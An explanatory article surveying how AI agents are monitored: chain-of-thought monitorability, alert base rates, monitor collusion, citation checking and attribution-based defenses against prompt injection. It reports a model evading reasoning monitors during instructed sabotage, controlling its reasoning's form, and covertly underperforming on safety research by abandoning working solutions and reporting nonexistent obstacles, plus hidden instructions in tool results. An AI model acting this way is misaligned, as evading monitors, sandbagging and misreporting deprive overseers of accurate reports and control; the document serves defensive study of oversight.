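That caution looks more justified with newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests, but its chain of thought was less useful to monitors. Much of the drop came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in some areas. In some health questions, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning justified them in a way that looked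 independent of that opinion.

Astra can also control the form of its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. A model with this ability could make its reasoning look harmless, though the results do not show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use.

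A better monitor can't recover information that the reasoning leaves out. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes training models to include more of what affected their decisions in their reasoning. It also defines a stricter measure, causal recall, which counts only outcomes that would not have occurred without a particular change to the input. Under the paper's assumptions, one recall measure is only an upper limit on causal recall, so a high score on it may be too optimistic.

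OpenAI's main reassurance is that it found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. If Astra cannot do this, the risk of evasion is mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures in four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models even when the models needed to write out their reasoning to reach the answer. Both findings can be true because a chain of thought can contain the necessary work and still omit the fact the monitor is looking for.

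OpenAI also told Astra to secretly carry out sabotage during ordinary coding work. Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading reasoning-only monitors, but it almost never evaded a full-context monitor designed for the test and set to flag anything doubtful. OpenAI's production system was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alerts that page the security team. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, but thezvi adds that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts.

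### Poor work that the monitors missed

The clearest monitoring failure so far came from ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra did AI safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment, according to OpenAI's November 2026 report as quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

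To test the suspicion, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the size of the gap after OpenAI removed certain runs:

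| Runs removed | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Monitoring for stated intentions would therefore have missed most of the problem. Flagging every ethical doubt would have caught more of it, but such doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning on safety tasks in employees' everyday use, far too often for people to review each one.

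OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the chain of thought. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI had already warned in its September system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

A plan to mislead the user in an agent's reasoning is a strong reason to investigate, even if the agent has not yet acted on it, but the absence of such a plan is weak evidence that the agent behaved well. In the Astra case, researchers found the problem by noticing poor results and comparing matched tasks.

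### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad behavior is rare. Suppose an operator runs one million sessions, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |

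Only 90 of about 1,090 alerts are real, or roughly 8%. In general, if *b* is the share of bad sessions, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Perfect recall would raise this share to only about 9%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%, so an operator with these numbers should reduce false alarms first.

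The monitor is still useful because about 1 in 12 flagged sessions is bad, compared with 1 in 10,000 sessions overall. But reviewing every alert would take more than 270 hours at 15 minutes each.

Real systems produce similar numbers of alerts. OpenAI replayed the final step of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor assigned a severity of 3 or higher to 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, or about 630 and 1,350 alerts per million tasks. These counts may include false alarms, so they don't measure rates of misbehavior. The monitor also flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks, or about 136,000 per million, which is why people can review only the higher levels.

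Outside tests designed to trigger them, all level 4 alerts have been false. The formula predicts this for behavior that almost never happens, but the false alerts make a real one easy to dismiss.

A second monitor can check the first one's alerts. If it confirmed 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, 81 real and 50 false alerts would remain, so 62% would be real. Adding the second monitor would also mean missing nine more sessions. The improvement depends on the second monitor not making the same mistakes as the first.

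### When one model reviews another of its own kind

Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad sessions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if their misses overlapped completely. Models from one company are likely to miss some of the same sessions because they share training data and methods. A more serious worry is that a misaligned model might deliberately avoid reporting a copy of itself.

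OpenAI's monitoring researchers accept that they need to watch for such collusion, but reply that several monitors, including older models, review each run, and that the most capable models are currently the best reviewers. The misbehavior they find mostly comes from agents trying too hard to complete the task, which gives a monitor little reason to protect them. This argument is weaker for the covert underperformance in safety research, because a monitor with similar training could share the agent's reluctance and accept its excuses.

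Operators can measure how much monitors overlap in what they miss by planting known bad runs and counting the ones that every monitor misses. Running the same monitor several times helps less than using different monitors, because it averages out chance variation in the verdicts but doesn't correct systematic errors.

Using another company's model as the monitor may not help if the agent's account of its actions is misleading. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a full-context monitor passed a harmful change because Astra had described it as a permitted test. Any monitor that relied on this description could make the same mistake. A better safeguard is to give the monitor the agent's actual permissions and an independent record of the change.

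### Long transcripts and cost

A long transcript may not fit into a monitor's input, and the steps that matter may be far apart. Rereading everything after each step also takes a lot of computation. For a run of 50 steps with 2,000 tokens each, the monitor reads 100,000 tokens if it reviews the transcript once at the end, 300,000 if it does so every ten steps, and 2.55 million if it does so after every step. Software can reduce the computation by reusing earlier results for text the monitor has already read.

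Another option is to give the monitor only the new steps and the harness's running list of facts about the run. The monitor can request the full transcript when something looks wrong. A summary written by the agent is a poor substitute because it may omit what the monitor needs.

OpenAI tested whole-run monitoring by replaying a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The test was imperfect because the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior. OpenAI designed the first version of the safeguards to be cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

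OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) notes that Anthropic reduced the overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on what the light check flagged. Those classifiers look for violations in a model's outputs, so the saving may be smaller for long agent runs. The second check also never receives what the first one misses, so if each catches 90% of the bad sessions it receives, the pair catches 81%.

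Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring high-risk agents more than low-risk ones, such as an agent that summarizes meeting notes. They cite network security, where companies may log only one data packet in a thousand. Sampling can estimate how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to catch rare ones. If the operator in the example above reviewed one session in a thousand, its sample would include a bad session only about one time in ten.

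## Checking whether cited sources support each statement

Monitors for harmful text and misconduct would probably miss the unsupported sales statement in the recall briefing. Finding it requires comparing each statement with the page it cites, because a citation is only the agent's claim that the page supports the statement.

### From a report to a list of verdicts

The check has four steps.

1. Split the report into statements that a source could confirm or contradict.
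2. Attach each citation to the statements it covers.
3. Retrieve the cited page as the agent saw it.
4. Judge whether the page supports the statement.

The simplest way to split a report is by sentence, but one sentence can contain several facts. Suppose the briefing said, "The recall covers 12,400 units and the company has paused sales," and notice A supports only one of those facts. A checker that keeps the sentence whole counts one failure out of one statement, while a checker that splits it counts one out of two. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), the number of pieces changes the score, and a model doing the splitting can alter the meaning. Splitting also has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, show that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can eventually yield the statement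 "California exists."

The Claimify method uses a language model to first remove anything that no source could verify, then resolve ambiguous wording, and finally split what is left into statements that make sense alone. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify sets the sentence aside instead of choosing an interpretation.

Removing context from a statement can reverse the verdict on whether it is true. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a man supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The shortened statement "John Smith supports government regulations" could look false if he opposes regulation in healthcare. They therefore propose treating missing context as important if adding it would change the verdict.

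A checker also needs a rule for matching citations to sentences, because a citation placed after two sentences may apply to both or only to the second. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply a citation to every preceding sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. Another checker might apply it only to the last sentence and count the others as uncited.

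The best copy of a page for the third step is the one in the trace. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) takes pages from the run's log instead of downloading them again, which avoids paywalls and pages that have changed.

Checks should allow more verdicts than yes or no. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses five: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. If a source supports only one part of a statement, the verdict is "partial". A failed download does not count as a contradiction.

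### Citation precision and citation recall

Two scores summarize the verdicts. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need a source

The recall briefing has three statements with one citation each, and two of the citations support their statements. Its precision is therefore 2/3, and so is its recall. Small changes to the briefing separate the two scores:

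| Version of the briefing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| As sent | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sales statement kept, its citation removed | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| A and B both cited for every statement | 2/6 | 2/3 |
| Sales statement deleted | 2/2 | 2/2 |

An agent can thus raise its precision by citing less, without making the briefing any more reliable. Both scores are needed to detect this.

Correct citations are harder to count when a statement combines sources. If a sentence gives the number of units from source A and the number of injuries from source B, each source supports only half of it. Liu and colleagues count a partial citation as correct only when the cited sources together support the whole statement and none does so alone. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) also counts a partial citation as correct when another source supports the whole statement alone,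 so the same report can get a higher precision score.

Some studies define citation precision differently, so a precision figure means little without its definition. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) defines it as the share of cited papers that appear on a reference list of correct ones. When the agent could cite only papers from that list, its precision was 100% by definition, although in one setting the cited papers supported only 37% of the statements attached to them.

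### Dead links and invented references

A working link may lead to an irrelevant page, and even a relevant page may not support the statement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that calls a Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The link works and the page covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. Similarly, Notice A is relevant to the sales statement but doesn't support it.

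The easiest thing to check is whether a cited link works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 23,269 web addresses cited by ten commercial systems. When a page did not load, software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. The address counted as stale if there was a copy and as hallucinated, or invented, if there was not.

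Depending on the system, between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses did not load, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as invented. The rate of invented addresses was 10.7% for two deep research agents combined, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

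The type of dead link can suggest its cause. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links were stale, which is consistent with a search index that contains outdated entries. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with ordinary search were stale, which suggests that these models wrote some addresses without retrieving them.

The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved can count as invented. This error pushes the rates up, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds. An operator with a complete trace can test this better by checking whether the cited address is among the pages the run retrieved.

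Agents with a link checker can repair most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged. The checker also returned no clear result for 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated requests. Repaired citations still need to be checked for support, because the agent may have replaced a dead link with a working link to a page that does not contain the cited fact.

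Invented references also appear in published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study that found them in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

### Fourteen models and three tests

Onweller and colleagues measured all three levels. They had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then extracted each cited sentence and downloaded the page it cited. A citation passed the link test if the page loaded, and the relevance test if a language model judged that the page covered the same topic. It passed the fact check if the page supported the statement's facts, numbers and dates, and failed if the page contradicted them, omitted them or left them uncertain. The team calibrated the fact-checking model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

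| Model | Facts supported | Page relevant | Link works | Reports with valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Codex | 54.1% | 91.9% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
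| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 88.3% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 80.7% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 82.9% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 51.4% | 64.9% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 60.6% | 80.8% | 30.0% |
| OSS-120B | 24.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% | 40.0% |

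For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but on average only about 55% of citations passed the fact check. Someone who only clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would greatly overestimate how well the sources support the reports. The three open models at the bottom of the table often failed to produce a cited report, and their scores may rest on very few reports. The study lists 130 research questions, but every figure in the last column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model and only five successful reports from Pixtral Large.

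The fact-check scores do not measure how much of the reports was false, because a true statement fails if the cited page omits it. The rule for attaching citations can also link a page to a sentence that the model was not citing it for. Because the software checked each source separately, a statement that needed two sources together would probably fail against both.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

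| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. At every depth, though, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Longer searches may also lead models to write more detailed statements, which are harder to support.

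Reading more of each source seems to help a model make statements that the source supports, at least if the model is small. Chaganti gave a 4-billion-parameter model either 400 or 1,500 characters of each paper it had found. With the longer extracts, the share of cited statements supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%. An operator could therefore try giving the drafting step fewer sources and more text from each.

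### How errors enter between steps

In larger research systems, the model that writes the report may never see the web pages. Subagents search and take notes, and a main agent, often called the orchestrator, merges the notes into a report. Suppose such a system prepared the recall briefing, and article B mentioned that the company was considering a pause in sales. A subagent could shorten this to "sales paused" in its notes. A summary of both pages could then list the pause under notice A. The orchestrator could also add a detail from memory while drafting, or drop a citation while merging sections.

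Hirsch and colleagues locate such errors by comparing each agent's output with the inputs that this agent received. A language model finds the passages in the input that support a sentence, then checks whether their citations carried over. It sorts errors into four types:

| Error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input does not fully support the sentence |
| Uncited input reliance | The input supports the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation |
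| Uncited output | The input had citations, but the sentence has none |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations, but some that it needs are missing |

The evaluation covered three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 research tasks. Steps that condensed a single document had the lowest error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled items. AI-Q's summaries of all the pages returned by a search had errors in 62.0% of sentences, and the notes its researcher agents wrote from those summaries had errors in 70.8%.

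To trace errors in the finished report, the method starts with a sentence that its citations do not support and tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent made no error, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports started with the orchestrator, although it made errors in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences. About 30% of the errors traced to the orchestrator were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. The orchestrator accounted for all of the errors in TrajectoryKit and 52.6% of those in MS-Agent, whose reports sometimes cited internal notes instead of sources.

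These shares probably understate how often earlier steps are at fault. The search stops at the first faulty agent it reaches, so if a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then lost its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The automatic verdicts matched the human ones on only 76% of 50 sentences.

The results still suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 50 test questions and the standard errors on recall were three to four points.

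### Receipts for individual statements

A correct citation can later end up attached to the wrong statement if someone edits the report or the cited page changes. To prevent this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, give each statement a receipt. It records where the statement appears in the output, the exact source passage with its position and hash, the page version, and a hash of all the run's events up to the answer. Another hash covers all these parts, so replacing any of them invalidates the receipt.

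They list seven properties that a checker can test separately:

| Property | What the checker confirms | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement binding | The statement is at the recorded place in the output | Someone moved the receipt for "12,400 units" to the sales statement |
| Source binding | The passage is at the recorded place in the source and matches its hash | Someone edited the stored copy of notice A |
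| Order binding | The events up to the answer are complete and in order | Someone deleted the search from the trace |
| Label separation | The agent had no access to the answers used for scoring | A test leaked its solutions |
| Replay | Another program can verify the saved files without running the agent | The files are damaged |
| Rerun consistency | A new run under the same settings produces the same trace hash | A tool or setting has changed |
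| Version and access binding | The page version and the agent's access rights match the record | Someone substituted a later version of notice A |

In 1,280 tests, Hu and colleagues swapped parts between statements, sources, runs and page versions. The receipts detected 1,275 of the swaps and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid records. Ordinary citations with a separate trace detected only 18% of swapped statements, and adding a shared run identifier raised this to 23%. Removing any one property from the receipts reduced detection of the matching attack to between 1.6% and 6.3%.

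Creating, checking and replaying a receipt took about 2 milliseconds in total, while a full rerun took 17 seconds. Rerun consistency is also the hardest property to achieve, because ordinary agents often take different steps the second time.

A valid receipt does not show that the passage supports the statement. The sales statement could have a valid receipt for an irrelevant sentence in notice A, so Hu and colleagues judge support separately. Their simplest rule, which looks for shared words, accepted all 16 statements designed to fool it. A stricter rule also compares numbers, names and dates, and checks for contradictions. On 384 pairs labeled by people, the stricter rule wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported statements, compared with 32.3% for the simplest rule. Like the hash chains described earlier, the receipts depend on an honest recorder.

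*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) links statements to sources before the agent writes anything. Software extracts statements from approved company documents and stores each with the file's hash and, where available, a page or line number. Only statements that pass the software's checks can appear in an answer as fact. This method suits a fixed collection of documents better than an open web search.

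### Errors by the judge

Most of these studies use a language model to judge support, and the choice of model can change the result considerably. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same outputs, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On a set of statement-citation pairs labeled by people, the strictest checker caught 97% of unsupported pairs but accepted only 25% of supported ones, while the most lenient caught 54% and accepted 90%.

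A more expensive judge model is not necessarily better at checking citations. Leung and colleagues tested eight models on 624 statements and citations, many of them deliberately misleading. The models' F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. Six models had helped prepare the correct labels. When those six disagreed about support, each matched the human reviewer's decision only 43% to 67% of the time.

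A statement may be easier to check when the judge is given an exact quotation instead of a whole page. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model and two people judged 70 medical statements paired with quotations, and any two of the three agreed on 89% to 91% of them.

An operator can also choose the threshold so that the judge misses few bad citations. Goo and colleagues do this with *n* citations that people have labeled unsupported. The judge gives each a support score, and software sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

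*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *α* is the share of unsupported citations the operator is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labeled examples and *α* = 0.1, *k* is 90, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. Flagging every citation at or below it catches a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds only if the new citations resemble the labeled ones. A poor judge will also flag many good citations at this threshold, and people then have to review them.

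### Missing pages, combined sources and wrong sources

If the harness saved no copy of a page, the check may be impossible. In a larger test by Rao and colleagues, sites refused automated access to 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses each model cited, mostly at academic publishers. These citations belong under "insufficient material". Counting them as unsupported would penalize an agent for citing journals behind a paywall, and leaving them out without saying so would hide how many citations went unchecked.

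When a statement combines sources, the judge needs all the cited passages at once. It should also check for reasoning steps that no source contains. If the briefing reported one injury per 4,133 recalled units, A and B would supply the two numbers, and the judge would have to repeat the division. If the briefing said that the injuries caused the recall, A and B together would not support the claim, even though each supplies part of it.

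A source can also support a statement that is false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) finds that misleading material leads research agents to false conclusions, and citations to such material can pass every test described here. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) omits one common citation score, partly because that score measures only whether a page supports a statement, not whether the page is reliable.

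*CompareDR* gives separate verdicts on the citation and on the fact. Additional sources can change only the verdict on the fact. For example, if the regulator later corrected its figure to 14,000 units, the version of notice A that the agent saw would still support "12,400 units", but the statement would need correcting. If another article confirmed that sales had stopped, the sales statement would be true, but its citation to notice A would still be wrong.

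## Finding which inputs influenced a passage or an action

A citation check compares a statement with the cited page, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote the statement. An agent can write a fact from memory and then cite a page that happens to support it. A page can also cause an action without justifying it, for example if it contains a hidden instruction to forward an email. To prevent a repeated error or unwanted action, an operator needs to know what influenced the agent.

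In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models cite passages they did not use. Six open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions from retrieved passages and cited them. The team then replaced one value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false value was using the passages, and a model that repeated the original was using its memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation.

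The rate depends on the edit. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The edit also has to replace the true value everywhere it appears. The first version of the edits left the passages' titles unchanged, so models could still read the true value there, and the measured rates were roughly twice as high.

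### Removing an input and measuring the change

The usual test of influence is ablation, which means removing an input and measuring how much less likely the passage becomes:

influence of input *i* = log *p*(passage | all inputs) − log *p*(passage | all inputs except *i*)

The log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. An input's influence on a passage is the passage's log probability with the input minus its log probability without it, so a positive value means that the input made the passage more likely. Suppose the log probability of "12,400 units" is −2 with notice A and −9 without it. The influence of A is −2 − (−9) = 7, so the notice made the passage about 1,100 times as likely (*e*⁷).

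Long passages tend to give larger differences, so some methods divide the difference by the number of tokens. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) also ignores the sign of the difference, because a word can influence a response by making it less likely.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to tool calls. Whenever an agent proposes a sensitive action, it compares the influence of the user's request with that of each tool result. The request normally has more influence, but a successful hidden instruction reverses this. When that happens, CausalArmor has another model remove instructions from the suspicious result, then has the agent decide again. In DoomArena, a test in which attackers adapt to the conversation, this cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Success on harmless tasks fell from 73.6%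 to 71.0%, and those tasks took 38% longer.

Testing inputs one at a time requires an extra calculation for each. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) instead removes many random combinations of inputs and fits a simple formula to the resulting probabilities, giving most inputs a weight of zero. Much of the later work is aimed at reducing the computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes methods that reuse earlier calculations, test groups of inputs before individual ones, or use a smaller model for scoring. It also introduces its own algorithm, which approximates all the one-at-a-time scores together, with a guarantee that depends on the model's behavior being stable.

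### Rescoring and replaying

One of the two ways to carry out an ablation is rescoring, which removes one input, keeps the rest of the transcript fixed and calculates how likely the same passage is without that input. Rescoring is fast because the model generates no new text, but it requires token probabilities, which commercial interfaces often do not provide. Kim and colleagues therefore used a small open model, Gemma-3-12B, as a stand-in. Stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks. This result is good evidence that they can detect an instruction that takes over an action, but weaker evidence that they can measure a page's slight influence on one sentence.

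Rescoring can also miss influence that has already spread to later parts of the transcript. If the agent wrote "three people were hurt" in its reasoning after opening article B, removing B leaves the number in the transcript, so B's measured influence on the briefing could be close to zero. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when they cleaned a tool result but left the agent's later reasoning in place. The average attack success rate was 1.75%, compared with 0.29% when they also blanked out that reasoning.

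A replay removes the input and runs the agent again from that point. The agent's later searches, reasoning and actions can all change, so a replay measures the input's total effect. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a defense called AgentSentry that uses such reruns to find the tool result at which an attacker took over. A replay needs saved copies of web pages, and a simulated mail tool so that the colleague doesn't receive the briefing again.

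Because the agent's behavior varies by chance, one replay is weak evidence. Suppose the sales statement appears in 8 of 10 replays with article B and in 3 of 10 without it. If B had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. If the counts were 40 of 50 and 15 of 50, there would be little doubt that B had an effect. The replays with B are necessary because the original run is only one sample of the agent's behavior with B.

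### When several sources contain the same fact

Suppose article B also gives the number of recalled units, and the log probabilities are as follows:

| Pages in the input | Log probability of "12,400 units" |
|---|---|
| A and B | −2 |
| A only | −2 |
| B only | −2 |
| Neither | −9 |

Removing A gives an influence of −2 − (−2) = 0, and so does removing B. Removing both gives 7. Removing only one page at a time would therefore make it seem that neither page mattered, although together they made the number far more likely.

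This can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the model already knew. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends one such method with a rule that classifies inputs without positive influence as things the model already knew. Here, the rule would wrongly classify both pages that way.

One remedy is to also test each page alone. Adding either A or B alone to an input with neither page raises the log probability by 7. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) combines both tests. For six pieces of context, it uses 13 conditions: all six together, each set of five, and each piece alone.

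Another remedy is the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Page A contributes 7 if it is added before page B and 0 if it is added after, so each page gets 3.5. The values add up to the full effect but don't show that either page would have been enough. Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 pages have more than a million combinations. It takes less computation to group the pages that contain the same fact and remove the whole group.

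Attackers can also exploit redundancy. If two pages contain the same hidden instruction, removing only one may not change what the agent does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that spreading an attack over several tool results could weaken the signal CausalArmor looks for.

An operator cannot remove what the model learned in training. If that included the recall, "12,400 units" could be likely even without A and B. Changing the number is therefore a better test than removing the pages. The operator could change it to 13,700 in every saved page and search extract, then check which number the agent writes. This would not show which page the agent used. Putting different numbers in A and B would show which page's number the agent uses when they disagree, but not which page it relied on when they agreed.

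Abbas and colleagues also tested whether ten methods, one of them their own, could identify answers from memory without asking the model again. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the only model they tried it on. The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value, and averaged 0.79.

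Even those methods mainly detected whether the model could answer from memory, not whether it did. For 220 answers, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the value without any passages, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of them. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar preference for context, which models used 87.1% of the time when memory and context were both sufficient.

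A standard support checker did no better than chance in the same comparison, but a checker that compared the numbers properly would have caught the answers given from memory, because the edited passages contradicted them. Unedited pages are harder to check, since a citation can be correct even though the model never used the page.

### Following untrusted data through a run

Information-flow tracking is a more cautious approach that records where influence was possible rather than measuring it. Software labels each input, applies the same labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before a sensitive tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label: integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which can list who may read the data.

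*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how labels combine. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

These rules become very restrictive once a language model is involved. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next, but any token in a language model's input may affect anything the model writes. A conservative tracker therefore gives the model's output every label in its input. In the recall run, the search in step 1 returns untrusted text, so the tracker labels everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, including the colleague's address in the email call, even though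 the user supplied it. A rule against sending email on the basis of untrusted data would block the briefing.

Costa and colleagues tested whole-context labeling on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. Labeling the whole context stopped every attack that broke the policy, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack.

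Their system, Fides, limits the spread by labeling each argument separately and keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. In the recall example, it could work as follows:

1. The harness stores the web pages in variables, and the planning model receives only the variables' names.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the pages and writes the briefing into another variable.
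3. The planning model calls the mail tool with the colleague's address and the name of that variable.
4. The harness checks the labels. The address has to be trusted, but the policy allows an untrusted message body.

A malicious page could put a false statement in the briefing but could not change the recipient. The unsupported sales statement would also pass, since the labels don't show whether a statement is true.

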